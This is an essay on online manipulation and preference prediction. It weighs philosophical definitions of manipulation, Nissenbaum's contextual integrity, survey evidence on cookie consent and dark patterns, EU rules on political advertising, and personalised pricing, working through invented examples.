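In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) describe manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally affects someone's decision without her knowledge, or in a way that defeats the assumptions she normally relies on. In their example, a man loves martinis but ought not to drink. If his friends parade martinis in front of him, they tempt him openly, and he can take their plan into account. But if they know he worries about his weight and quietly post articles about the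 calories in alcohol where he will see them, Susser and colleagues think this is manipulation, even though he makes a better decision as a result.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, replies that plenty of manipulation happens in the open. His character Zaire is an expert in targeted advertising. As she approaches thirty, she starts seeing advertisements for baby products across the web, and she knows exactly why. She had no plans to have children and tries to ignore the advertisements, but she begins to have doubts. Susser and colleagues say that a person who gives in to open temptation either couldn't resist it, and so was coerced, or could have resisted it, and so acted on bad reasons. Neither description fits Zaire very well. Nobody forced her, and the advertisements wore her down through repetition without giving her any reason to want a baby.

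Klenk also points out that the definition oddly makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. If a customer notices that a car salesman is playing on his pride, the influence is no longer hidden, so the salesman hasn't manipulated him. Governments might then conclude that they should train the public instead of restraining the salesmen. Susser and colleagues can avoid some of this because they mainly judge practices. A strategy is manipulative if a reasonable person would expect it to manipulate people, even if some of them see through it.

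Robert Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as a broad kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that the manipulator himself considers faulty, such as a false belief or an excessive fear. Shakespeare's Iago does this when he makes Othello jealous without cause. The definition is useful in politics because it doesn't condemn every appeal to emotion. In *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), Noggle observes that Churchill's wartime speeches stirred people's feelings without being manipulative. He contrasts them with Lyndon Johnson's "Daisy" advertisement of 1964, in which a small girl counts petals before a nuclear explosion and a voice hints that Johnson's opponent might start a war. If its makers thought that fear was exaggerated, they were manipulating voters. But a campaign advertisement can have dozens of makers, who may disagree about how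 much fear is justified.

In Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a politician who cares nothing for the environment wins office by giving voters good arguments for protecting it. Klenk thinks she manipulates them, although they end up with sound reasons for a true conclusion. Many people would call her insincere but not manipulative. Peer pressure is a clearer counterexample, because a student who hates drinking but joins in to keep his cheap room in a fraternity house isn't mistaken about his situation.

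Cases like his have led some writers to describe manipulation as pressure that is stronger than persuasion and weaker than coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. Not all manipulation involves pressure, since Iago puts none on Othello, and most of these writers claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate people. In 2025 Noggle tried to unite pressure and trickery by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, which may be a faulty belief or emotion, or a choice against one's better judgment. But the student may have judged correctly that the room is worth a few beers. If so, he made no mistake of either kind, and Noggle would have to say that nobody manipulated him.

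On Klenk's own definition, a person acts manipulatively if she wants someone to do, think or feel something and chooses her method without caring whether it shows him any reasons to do so. This covers guilt trips, peer pressure, insincere politicians and people who manipulate others without realising it. It doesn't cover a marketer whose poster explains what a medicine really does, even if he doesn't care about the patients' wider aims.

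Klenk's definition covers too much. Parents who distract a toddler from a biscuit don't care whether the distraction gives him a reason to leave it alone. Ruth's streaming service puts the road movie at the top of her screen because people tend to play what is there, and it would use another position if that worked better. This is manipulative by Klenk's definition, yet Ruth is glad of it. Klenk accepts that manipulation isn't always wrong, but then something else has to explain why it is wrong when a political party does it and all right when a streaming service does.

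### One profile, two advertisements

Suppose a data broker sells the same profile of Ruth to a shoe shop and a political party. It shows that she walks to work, that her shoes are probably worn out, and that her mother is waiting for a hip operation. It also shows that she is most likely to buy after eleven on Sunday nights, when she can't sleep and worries about what her colleagues think of her.

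The shop and the party each send her an advertisement that does not mention the profile. The shop's arrives at 11.30 on a Sunday night and shows a pair of shoes in her size, with the words "People notice your shoes" and a genuine discount that ends in ten minutes. The party's arrives at lunchtime on Tuesday. It says, truthfully, that waits for hip operations at her local hospital have risen from 14 weeks to 19, and explains how the party would pay for more surgeons.

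| Manipulation as | Shoe advertisement | Campaign advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Partly: the timing gives her no reason to buy | No: she gets facts to weigh |
| Hidden influence | Yes: she doesn't know why it came at that hour | Yes, unless she realises the party picked it for her |
| Trickery | Yes, if the shop thinks her worry about colleagues is excessive | No, if the party thinks the waits are worth worrying about |
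| Pressure | Slightly: she has ten minutes to decide | No: she loses nothing by ignoring it |
| Carelessness | Yes, if the shop would use whatever sells | Only if the party didn't care whether it gave her reasons |

The shoe advertisement does worse on every line except hidden influence. Susser and colleagues treat hiddenness as the only strictly necessary condition for manipulation, and exploiting a weakness as a means of achieving it. Taken literally, their definition implies that the party manipulates Ruth just by choosing her without telling her. That seems harsh, and the party could easily fix it by adding "You are seeing this because you have read about hip operations". The shop would probably sell fewer shoes if it added "You are seeing this because you spend more when you can't sleep".

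This suggests testing whether an advertisement depends on manipulation by asking whether it would still work if the advertiser disclosed the prediction behind it. The test is only rough, because Zaire knew about the prediction and the advertisements still affected her.

The party could instead have sent Ruth a picture of an old woman crying on a hospital trolley at 11.30 on Sunday night, and the shop could have told her on Tuesday that its shoes were waterproof. In that case, only the party would have manipulated her. Anyone who thinks the wrong lies in manipulation therefore has to object to some uses of preference prediction in shopping and accept some in politics.

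People may still be right to expect worse from politics than from shops. A shop that catches Ruth at a weak moment risks a return and a bad review, while a party needs her for only one day, and she can't take back her vote. Susser and colleagues give another reason to be stricter about politics, which is that democratic institutions are supposed to reflect decisions citizens have made for themselves. But this reason goes beyond manipulation itself, because it makes the same trick worse in politics on the basis of what votes are for. That is close to Elster's argument about choices that affect everyone.

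### Wants and weaknesses

The Tuesday and Sunday advertisements both used a prediction about what Ruth wants, but the Sunday one also used a prediction about when and how she is easiest to influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum point out in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) that a detailed profile can reveal both.

In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when users as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure", so that advertisers could reach them at those moments. Facebook called the report misleading and denied targeting advertising this way. Susser and colleagues are certain that the practice would be manipulative and question only whether Facebook engaged in it. Such advertising is designed to pick out individuals and exploit their insecurity, and it can do so without involving politics or a bad product.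 Few teenagers would know why they were seeing that advertisement at that moment.

The best-known political case is Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked on the 2016 American election. A few hundred thousand Facebook users took a personality quiz that gave its developer access to their accounts and their friends', perhaps 87 million in all. The company claimed it could predict every American adult's personality, including how much each one tended to worry, and tailor messages to it. One of its founders later said it had set out to target people's "inner demons". Susser and colleagues also count this as manipulative, though they admit nobody knows how well it worked.

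However, not every personality trait is a weakness. A party that tells an orderly voter it has costed all its plans is addressing something she cares about, whereas it would be exploiting her if it sent her alarming stories because it had learned that she worries easily.

Uber's messages to its drivers show how small the difference can be between a manipulative message and one that is not. When a driver tried to log off, the app might tell him he was $10 short of making $330. Susser and colleagues don't consider this manipulative because, although it plays on people's fondness for reaching a goal, the message is open and not closely targeted. They would worry if the company secretly timed such messages for when a driver had bills to pay. The driver wants money in both cases, but in the second the company would be using a prediction of when he was desperate.

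A company can exploit customers' weaknesses without anybody looking for them. Suppose a shop lets software choose when to show its advertisement and gets these (invented) results.

| Per 1,000 people shown it | Tuesday lunchtime | Sunday night |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs sold | 20 | 60 |
| Pairs returned | 2 | 30 |
| Pairs kept | 18 | 30 |

The software will choose Sunday night even if the shop rewards it only for shoes that customers keep, and it can do so without information about who is tired or lonely. Half the Sunday buyers returned their shoes, compared with a tenth of the Tuesday buyers, which suggests the software may have found a time when customers are vulnerable. A shop that wanted to avoid exploiting people could track the return rate as well as sales, though this would miss customers who regret buying the shoes but find returning them too much trouble.

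The software may not have manipulated anyone by Susser and colleagues' definition, which requires somebody to hide the influence on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several alternatives. We could drop the requirement of intent, say that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or blame designers who took too little care to prevent it. Ruth's complaint seems much the same whether a manager or a program chose Sunday night, which counts in favour of a definition that doesn't require intent.

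A shop isn't entitled to wait until customers are tired to show them an advertisement, even though some will inevitably be tired when they see it. The shop might object that an advertisement has to arrive at some hour, just as something has to come first in a feed. People have defended nudges (small changes to how a choice is presented) on similar grounds. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a man on a crowded subway train. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

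### Does advertising control anyone?

Philosophers and economists argued about advertising long before it was personalised. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called it "the manipulation of consumer desire". He compared the consumer to a man assailed by demons that gave him a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash another. As Noggle notes, Galbraith was also concerned that advertising as a whole made people favour private purchases over public goods, even if no single advertisement did so.

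In the 1980s Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp argued that advertising can be manipulative when it works by something other than giving information. Robert Arrington thought advertising seldom manipulated anyone or undermined their autonomy. His argument resembles Frankfurt's endorsement account. A man who buys hair dye to look younger usually approves of that wish, so it is his own. Crisp replies, roughly, that the man's approval isn't enough if he would reject the desire once he learned how the advertiser had produced it. Arrington seems right about the waterproof shoes on Tuesday, and Crisp about the shoes on Sunday night.

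Michael Phillips added a more practical defence of advertising in 1997. He gathered a large body of evidence and concluded that some advertising is manipulative but that critics vastly overestimate its power. His evidence came from a time when most advertisers sent everyone the same message, so a critic could argue that his conclusion no longer holds now that advertisers can predict individual preferences.

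In *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, White (2024) doubts that automated influence has changed people very much. He argues against what he calls the control argument, the claim that apps and targeted advertisements seize people's attention and people can't prevent it. Psychologists used to divide attention into voluntary attention and attention that sights and sounds capture automatically. Many now think that past experience, motives and feelings also affect attention, and that people can learn to ignore a distraction they see every day.

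White also cites figures suggesting that targeted advertising mostly fails. About a third of clicks on display advertisements are fraudulent or accidental. The share of people who click on a banner has fallen from 44% in 1994 to less than 1%. In one 2009 study, around 8% of users accounted for 85% of clicks. Many clicks come from loyal customers who would probably have bought the product anyway. A 2013 study of more than a million customers found that online advertisements had little or no effect on people between 20 and 40.

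This is a good reply to anyone who thinks advertisers control people, but a weaker reply to Ruth. If five million sleepless people see an advertisement aimed at them and it sways one in a thousand, it has still moved 5,000 people at a bad moment. Click counts also leave out anyone who sees the shoes online and buys them in a shop. And much of the evidence is more than ten years old, from before software could write a different message for every reader.

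White himself thinks automated influence is harmful, but for a different reason: it can lead to value collapse, an idea he borrows from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. For example, someone might buy a fitness tracker because she wants to be healthy, which involves sleep, food, stress and much else. The tracker counts her steps, and gradually the step count replaces health as her goal. Nguyen calls this value capture. Value collapse follows when the narrower goal also narrows her attention, so that she no longer notices things that might have shown her what the count leaves out. She could attend to them, but has little motivation to. White also mentions Claire Benn and Seth Lazar's point that small effects on individuals can add up to a lot of power for a few companies.

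White thinks online services do this to friendship by counting followers, and that advertisers do something similar when they tie an ideal to a product. A company that persuades enough people that its shoes are cool has changed what "cool" means to them, even if nobody clicks on its ads. His experimental evidence is rather thin. People who had earned money by spotting a certain colour were later slower at a different task when that colour appeared, although it no longer mattered. This falls well short of showing a change in what someone wants from her friends, and White admits that the laboratory conditions were unlike the online world.

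If value collapse happens, it can shape people's preferences without manipulating them. A step counter, for example, openly shows users what it measures, and its makers may sincerely want people to be healthier. Value collapse can also happen as easily with exercise or music as with politics, so it gives people a reason to be wary of services they like.

### Manipulation and the law

Sunstein argued in 2025 for a legal right against manipulation, with applications that include AI, deepfakes and deliberate obstacles to cancelling a subscription. He doubts that anyone can define the everyday idea precisely, but thinks an approximate definition is enough for a law if it identifies the forms governments should regulate. Under his earlier definition, quoted by Klenk, an influence is manipulative to the extent that it "fails to sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection.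 Susser and colleagues object that "sufficiently" involves an unstated value judgment. This may be less of a problem in law, because courts routinely decide what is "reasonable".

Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation is a wrong of its own. She argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it infringes some other right. But it isn't obvious which right the shop infringed on Sunday night. Its advertisement contained nothing false, and Ruth was free to ignore it. If the shop still wronged her, Gibert needs to identify a right that it infringed, perhaps one concerning the use of Ruth's data.

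Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three conditions are all met. The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. And that decision must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to. The article also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same threshold of harm. The bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

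The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in the same month. They do not bind the courts, but they show how the Commission interprets the law. A system can fall under the ban even if nobody designed it to manipulate, as with the software that settled on Sunday night, because a distorting effect is enough. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself, but in one example from the guidelines, software would break the law by targeting advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor areas who are in severe financial difficulty. Susser and colleagues had imagined much the same case in 2019.

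The shoe advertisement almost certainly falls below the threshold, because the likely damage is an unwanted pair of shoes, though other consumer law might still apply. Few philosophers would accept harm as the test of whether manipulation is wrong, since manipulating someone for her own good can still wrong her. A harm requirement is easier to defend as a limit on what governments punish, because without it regulators might have to investigate every charity appeal that uses a sad song. But it works poorly in politics, where one manipulated vote hardly ever changes a result. A regulator would have to show significant harm to a whole group of people, which would be difficult even after a close election.

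Article 5 also does not address how the party found out that Ruth's mother needed an operation. Ruth had looked up the waiting times on the hospital's website, and even Tuesday's honest advertisement depended on somebody passing that information on.

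## The view that consent and context decide

Ruth looked up hospital waiting times because her mother was in pain, and she had no idea that a political party would learn of it. Privacy researchers offer two explanations of what went wrong. One is that prediction is acceptable only when the person has agreed to it, and Ruth hadn't. The other is what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity. On this view, information should move only as the norms of its original setting allow, and people don't expect a hospital's website to supply political campaigns. Both views lead to the same conclusion about Ruth's case, but they would lead to different ones if she had clicked "accept all" on the hospital's cookie notice without reading it, as she may well have done.

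### The elements of an information flow

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information rather than secrecy. When tenants show landlords their finances, or lawyers tell clients where they trained, they lose no privacy, so they are not trading it for convenience. A flow is appropriate if it fits the norms of its social setting, such as health care, shopping or politics. To check whether it does, we need to know who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what condition it passes. The condition might be that the person consents, but it might also be that the law requires the flow, or that the recipient keeps the information secret or pays for it.

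Suppose a supermarket records what Ruth buys and uses the record to suggest products. Later it sells the record to a party that wants to find voters who worry about their health.

| | Shopping suggestions | Political targeting |
|---|---|---|
| About whom | Ruth | Ruth |
| Sender | Ruth, by shopping | The supermarket |
| Recipient | The supermarket | A political party |
| Kind of information | Her purchases | Her purchases, as a sign of her health worries |
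| Condition | She hands it over in order to buy things | The party pays for it |

The purchases are the same, but every row except the top one has changed. So Ruth can consistently welcome a reminder to buy painkillers and resent a leaflet based on the same receipts. This may also explain some of the acceptability gap, since a survey question about recording purchases usually leaves out who will see the record.

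On a large platform, though, the data may not move. A party can ask a social media company to show its advertisement to people who probably worry about their health, and the company can pick them without telling the party who they are. The sender and recipient are the same as when the company suggests a gardening group, and only the use is different. Nissenbaum's list doesn't include use as a separate item. Her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add it, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded, partly because a company can avoid limits on a flow of data by buying the company that holds the data. Prediction seems an even better reason to add use, because so much prediction happens inside a single company.

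Prediction also produces information that nobody shared. Nissenbaum retells a story in which a priest mentions at a party that the first person who ever confessed to him had committed a murder. A guest then greets the priest warmly and says he was the first to confess to him. Anyone who heard both remarks can infer that the guest confessed to murder, though neither remark reveals this alone. Similarly, Ruth might not mind a shop knowing that she has bought ginger tea and vitamins, but mind very much that it has worked out she is pregnant. A norm about purchase records doesn't settle whether the shop may infer a pregnancy from them.

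Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favor of existing norms. But existing norms can be bad, and defending all of them would block useful changes, so she compares them with the new practice. She asks whose interests each serves, how each fits with values such as fairness and political freedom, and which better serves the purposes of the setting. For example, patients who fear that employers will see their records may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of health care. The same reasoning can justify overriding a patient's wishes, as when doctors report an infectious disease to public health officials. On this theory, consent is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a flow of information proper.

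The theory accounts well for Ruth's anger about the advertisement, but it is less helpful with her news feed. The app records what she reads to choose what she reads next, much as the streaming service does with films, and the data stays in the setting where it was collected. A defender of the theory could argue that news is supposed to inform citizens and that ranking it by predicted clicks defeats this purpose. That may be right, but the objection concerns the feed's effect on her beliefs and doesn't depend on whether her data moved.

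### Testing contextual integrity with surveys

Nissenbaum and the business ethicist Kirsten Martin have tested the theory with vignette surveys. *Measuring Privacy* (Martin and Nissenbaum 2016) asked 569 people how well short scenarios met their privacy expectations, varying who received the data and what they used it for. These changes strongly affected how people judged even "sensitive" information. It mattered little by comparison whether respondents were privacy "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" or "unconcerned", the categories into which earlier researchers had sorted Americans. Even the unconcerned rated the scenarios, on average, as falling short of their expectations.

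A later study, Martin and Nissenbaum's *What Is It About Location?* (2020), asked a nationally representative sample of 1,500 Americans how "OK" it was for different organisations to track someone's location in public. People objected most consistently to data brokers and other companies that pool data. They reacted more strongly when tracking revealed a place, such as home or work, than when it produced coordinates. The length of tracking no longer mattered once a scenario stated what the tracker had inferred. Perhaps people dislike long surveillance mainly because of what it reveals, which would fit Nissenbaum's concern about inference.

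These studies support the claim that context matters, but the evidence that people find political use especially bad is weaker. In *The effects of targeted political advertising on user privacy concerns* (2023), Baum, Abramova and colleagues asked 300 online workers to imagine a video platform that used their data to tailor advertisements. Half read about product advertisements and half about political ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in how concerned they were about the use of any of 16 kinds of data. Even for data on political views, average concern was 2.62 out of 5 when the advertisement was for a product and 2.53 when it was political.

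The experiment could have missed a small difference. But in earlier surveys, including those by Smith and by Kozyreva and colleagues, each respondent answered questions about both kinds of advertising, which may have encouraged them to draw a distinction they wouldn't otherwise have drawn.

In another experiment, with 262 usable responses, people chose between versions of a video app that differed in price, daily limits and advertising. The table shows how each kind of advertising affected the odds that someone would choose a version, relative to an app without advertisements, which is set at 1.

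| | Products | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Same advertisements for everyone | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Targeted advertisements | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The earlier surveys lacked this comparison. Targeting reduced the odds by roughly a third for both products and politics. Political advertisements were less popular than product advertisements by a similar proportion, whether or not they were targeted. So people may dislike both targeting and political advertising without finding the combination especially offensive. Even the extra dislike of political advertisements is uncertain, because the difference between the two targeted versions wasn't statistically significant.

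In both experiments the platform kept the data and chose the advertisements itself. Baum and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which people were less willing to sell their data to a political party than to an advertising network. Perhaps people mind a party having their data more than they mind a platform using it on the party's behalf. Nissenbaum's original list, which has no entry for how data is used, would predict this.

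### Four things to agree to

If Ruth clicks "accept" on the supermarket's website, she may agree to let it record her purchases. She may also agree to a particular use of that record, such as suggesting products. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, consent has to be specific, so agreeing to product suggestions doesn't cover political advertising.

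Agreeing to be influenced is different from agreeing to share data. Someone who goes to a political rally accepts that the speakers will try to win her over, whatever they know about her. But someone who lets a shop store her receipts hasn't agreed to hear from it when she is easiest to persuade. Cookie notices cover the use of data but seldom mention influence, so a company could have valid consent to use a person's data and still manipulate her with it.

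A person can also agree to be changed. Ruth might ask her streaming service to wean her off true crime and teach her to enjoy opera. On the endorsement account of autonomy, this seems acceptable because she wants the new taste. But she can't know beforehand what having it will be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some choices, such as having a child, are hard to assess in advance because they change what a person values. Withdrawing consent is also difficult. The GDPR requires that withdrawing be as easy as agreeing, but if Ruth comes to love opera, she will no longer have her old reasons to withdraw. The service could at least agree on a stopping point with her and then show her what she said she wanted at the start.

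Consent to having one's beliefs changed raises a harder problem. People often agree in advance to a process that will change their beliefs because they expect it to lead them to the truth. They sign up for a chemistry course, for example, or serve on a jury knowing that the judge will exclude some evidence. Suppose Ruth instead asks her feed to convince her that hospital waits are falling, whether or not they are. She would have to forget her request for it to work, as the people of Credam do.

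A milder case is a nervous flyer who asks her husband to send her only reassuring facts about planes. She knows he is selecting them, but they may calm her down anyway. She can reasonably agree to this, partly because flying is safe and partly because it affects hardly anyone else. But if Ruth gladly agreed to one-sided news about hospitals, her vote would also affect her neighbours, who had not agreed to the arrangement.

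Consent obtained by manipulation is usually considered invalid. We ask for consent so that a person can decide what others may do to her, and if a surgeon gets a patient's signature by exaggerating the danger of waiting, the decision is partly his. Prediction can make consent circular. A company that predicts a user will be tired at 11.30 on a Sunday night could ask for her consent then, and later cite that consent as its permission to make predictions about her.

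The design of a notice always influences people's answers somewhat, and that alone doesn't invalidate their consent. But if a small change in design reverses most people's answers, those answers are very weak evidence of what they want.

### What people do when asked

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) tested different cookie notices on 82,890 visitors to a German-language shopping website. One version listed the site's purposes for using data, such as analytics and marketing, with a box for each. Among visitors who either accepted or declined everything, 84% accepted when the boxes were already ticked, compared with 0.2% when they were empty. In the paper's comparison data, from about 2,000 websites that used notices from a company called Cookiebot, the figures were 99% and 6%.

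Neither figure is a good measure of what people wanted. Most visitors probably pressed whatever would remove the notice. Of 61 people who clicked on a notice and then answered a survey, 44 said they clicked because it annoyed them. When the notice had only two buttons, more people accepted than declined, so the effort of ticking boxes may partly explain why almost everyone refused when the boxes started out empty.

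European law doesn't count pre-ticked boxes as consent, but many websites used them anyway. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues examined consent notices on 680 popular British websites in September 2019, when Britain was still in the EU. They checked whether consent required a clear action, whether refusing was as easy as accepting, and whether all optional boxes started empty. Only 11.8% of the sites passed all three tests, and half had no "reject all" button. News sites seem to have been no better. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites a manual inspection of 300 notices from news outlets, 297 of which used dark patterns, designs that trick or steer people into a choice.

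Nouwens and colleagues also used a browser extension to show consent notices to 40 people during their ordinary browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. The participants were mostly students or graduates living in the United States, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere. Only 17 of 1,280 answers selected particular purposes or companies, which is the kind of specific choice the law envisages. British sites that listed the companies receiving data named a median of 315, and reading a typical site's descriptions of them would have taken about half an hour.

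Apple's prompt is a better test because people have to choose. Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites, and it controls the wording of the two buttons. Analytics companies have estimated that between about a quarter and nearly half of people agree, depending largely on whether the estimate counts all users or only those who saw the question. Quantcast, a large supplier of cookie notices, reported that more than 90% of users consented. The questions differ somewhat, but much of the gap is probably due to how companies ask.

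Martin and Nissenbaum dispute the "privacy paradox", which is often cited as evidence that the public cares less about privacy than it claims. The supposed paradox is that people tell surveys they care about privacy, then hand over their data for a loyalty card. Those who cite it treat actions as better evidence than words. Martin and Nissenbaum reply that surveys ask about privacy in general, whereas people share information in particular situations, many of which they find appropriate. Someone can therefore worry about data brokers and still tell a pharmacist about a rash without being inconsistent.

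The communication researchers Nora Draper and Joseph Turow offer another explanation, which they call digital resignation. People want control over their data but have stopped trying to get it because they have concluded that they can't. In a 2015 survey by Turow and colleagues, 58% of Americans both wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and accepted that they had little. Some of the answers Utz and colleagues collected also suggest resignation. Of 94 people asked what would happen if they declined cookies, 12 expected the site to act as if they had accepted them. Another 28 expected to lose access to the site, so they may have accepted because they saw no alternative.

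The empty boxes fit both indifference and resignation, because people who didn't care would leave them empty too. An easy way to refuse should make little difference to indifferent people, whereas resigned people should use it. Apple's prompt has no default, and more than half of users appear to refuse, which fits resignation better. But they give up nothing by refusing, so this doesn't show how much they would give up for privacy.

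Resignation also creates a difficulty for contextual integrity, because if people come to expect every company to share their data, sharing starts to look like the norm. Nissenbaum can answer that a norm has to serve people's interests and the purposes of its setting, but then she can't rely on surveys of what people expect.

Nouwens and colleagues suggest that browser agents or "consent predictors" could take over the tiresome work of answering consent notices, and an AI assistant could do the same. If Ruth tells her assistant to refuse everything inessential, it carries out a decision she has made. But if it accepts something because it predicts that she would have said yes, it is doubtful that she has consented. The GDPR requires her to signal her agreement "by a statement or by a clear affirmative action", and a prediction that she would agree is neither. She can also correct a wrong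 refusal the next day, but by then a wrong acceptance may have sent her data to 315 companies.

### Different rules for different domains

EU law combines the two views, and its conditions become stricter as prediction moves from films to politics.

| Use of a prediction | Main condition in EU law |
|---|---|
| Film suggestions from a streaming service | A legal basis under the GDPR, which need not be consent |
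| Feeds and product rankings on the largest platforms | Users can choose a version not based on profiling |
| Advertisements on online platforms | No profiling that uses sensitive data |
| Online political advertisements | Separate, explicit consent, and no profiling that uses sensitive data |

The rules in the middle two rows come from the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. Its rule on feeds covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including large online shops. It doesn't cover a service like Netflix, which shows its own catalogue. Companies can keep the profiled feed as the default, so the rule helps only people who find the version without profiling and stay on it. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a more direct and lasting way to choose a feed without profiling, after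 the campaign group Bits of Freedom complained that the apps kept switching people back.

The ban on using sensitive data applies even if the user consents, which is closer to Nissenbaum's view than to the consent view. Sensitive data include health, religion, sexual orientation and political opinions, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals these can count too. It is less clear how well the law works in practice. A European Commission study, *Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks* (2026), concluded that the Act had not yet made it clearer whether large platforms' measures against harmful advertising are effective.

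EU Regulation 2024/900, on political advertising, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. A company may use personal data to target a political advertisement online only if it collected the data directly from the person and she explicitly consented to its use specifically for political advertising. The regulation also forbids profiling based on sensitive data for this purpose, even with consent. A party can still place an advertisement beside articles about hospitals, where every reader will see it.

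The EU's rules mostly govern where data come from and what kind they are, so they can forbid an honest advertisement and permit a manipulative one. Two advertisements used the data broker's profile of Ruth. The party's honest advertisement about hip operations would be illegal because it relied on bought data about her mother's health. The shoe shop's manipulative Sunday-night advertisement might well be legal, provided that Ruth had accepted the right cookies and the profile recorded only when she buys and not why.

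Nobody knows how many Europeans would consent to political targeting, because the largest companies left the market instead of asking them. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) called the requirements of the EU's political advertising regulation unworkable and complained of legal uncertainty. Meta stopped carrying such advertisements in the EU on 6 October 2025, and Google also withdrew. Dachwitz (2026), in *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD*, a commentary on netzpolitik.org, argues that the companies acted out of calculation and could have followed the rules. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) puts more of the blame on legislators. The group, which tracks political advertising, thinks the platforms would probably have stayed if the regulation had covered only transparency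 and checks on advertisers, not targeting.

The withdrawal has been incomplete. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found Irish politicians still advertising on Meta in September 2026, although the company rejects such advertisements when it learns of them. Officials are still putting parts of the regulation into practice. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026), a pilot public archive of political advertisements opened for voluntary use on 12 October 2026 and will record who paid for each one and how much. The Commission met companies and other interested groups on 4 November to review how the rules were working.

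The ban affected some parties much more than others. Who Targets Me calculates that German parties and other political groups spent about €14 million on online advertisements in the three months before the February 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75% of spending on the major platforms, while the Greens spent around ten times as much. Who Targets Me thinks the loss of this advertising probably influenced the Saxony-Anhalt state election result in September 2026, but its figures don't measure how many votes the advertising had been winning.

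Candidates in the EU can still post on Facebook and Instagram for free, and the feeds still favour posts that stir emotions. If Meta predicts that an alarming post about hospitals will hold Ruth's attention, it can show her the post without asking for separate consent, and the party that wrote it doesn't have to pay.

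## The view that it depends on whose interests the predictor serves

According to the last of the six explanations, Ruth is uneasy because Meta can profit from holding her attention whether or not this does her any good. If an alarming post about hospitals keeps her reading, Meta can sell that attention to advertisers. A waiter and a card sharp may both be good at guessing what people are thinking, but people welcome the skill only in the waiter, who uses it to serve them.

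The simpler version of this view concerns a single relationship, such as Ruth's with a shop. The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar have developed another version, which concerns the whole system of prediction and the companies that control it.

### Aligned and opposed interests

Two parties' interests are aligned over an outcome if both do better when it happens, and opposed if one gains what the other loses. A streaming service funded by subscriptions does well when Ruth enjoys her evenings, so an accurate guess about road movies helps them both. A feed funded by advertising does well when she keeps scrolling, which she may regret. The political party is a mixed case. It wants her vote, but if it also wants shorter hospital waits, as she does, voting for it may help her get them.

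An obvious objection is that a seller's interests always differ from a buyer's. Both normally gain from a sale, but every extra pound on the price is a pound less for the buyer. If any such conflict made prediction objectionable, people should object to shopping recommendations, but most accept them. So a defender of the view needs to claim, more narrowly, that a prediction is objectionable when someone profits by using it to make the person worse off than she would have been without it.

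Personalised pricing, which uses data about a customer to decide what to charge her, is a good test of this claim. Many people resent it, though it happens entirely within shopping.

### One estimate, two uses

Suppose a shop estimates from Ruth's past purchases that she would pay up to £90 for a waterproof coat. It stocks one at £80, which it bought for £50, and another at £200. It puts the £80 coat at the top of her screen and she buys it. The coat is worth £90 to her, so she gains £10, and the shop makes £30. Without the estimate, she might have seen the £200 coat first and given up.

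Now suppose the shop uses the same estimate to charge Ruth £89. She still buys the coat, but gains £1 instead of £10. The prediction is just as accurate as before, but its only effect is to move £9 from her to the shop.

Colin would pay at most £65 for a coat, so he doesn't buy one priced at £80. A shop that can predict his limit might offer him the coat for £64.

| Prices | Ruth gains | Colin gains | Shop gains | Total |
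|---|---|---|---|---|
| £80 for everyone | £10 | £0 | £30 | £40 |
| £89 for Ruth, £64 for Colin | £1 | £1 | £53 | £55 |
| £80 for Ruth, £64 for Colin | £10 | £1 | £44 | £55 |

An economist could point out that the prices in the middle row produce £15 more value than a single price, because Colin gets a coat. But the two customers together gain only £2 instead of £10. Nor does Colin's coat depend on overcharging Ruth, since the shop makes £14 on his sale anyway. (In a business with high fixed costs, such as an airline, the higher fares might be what keeps the cheap seats available.)

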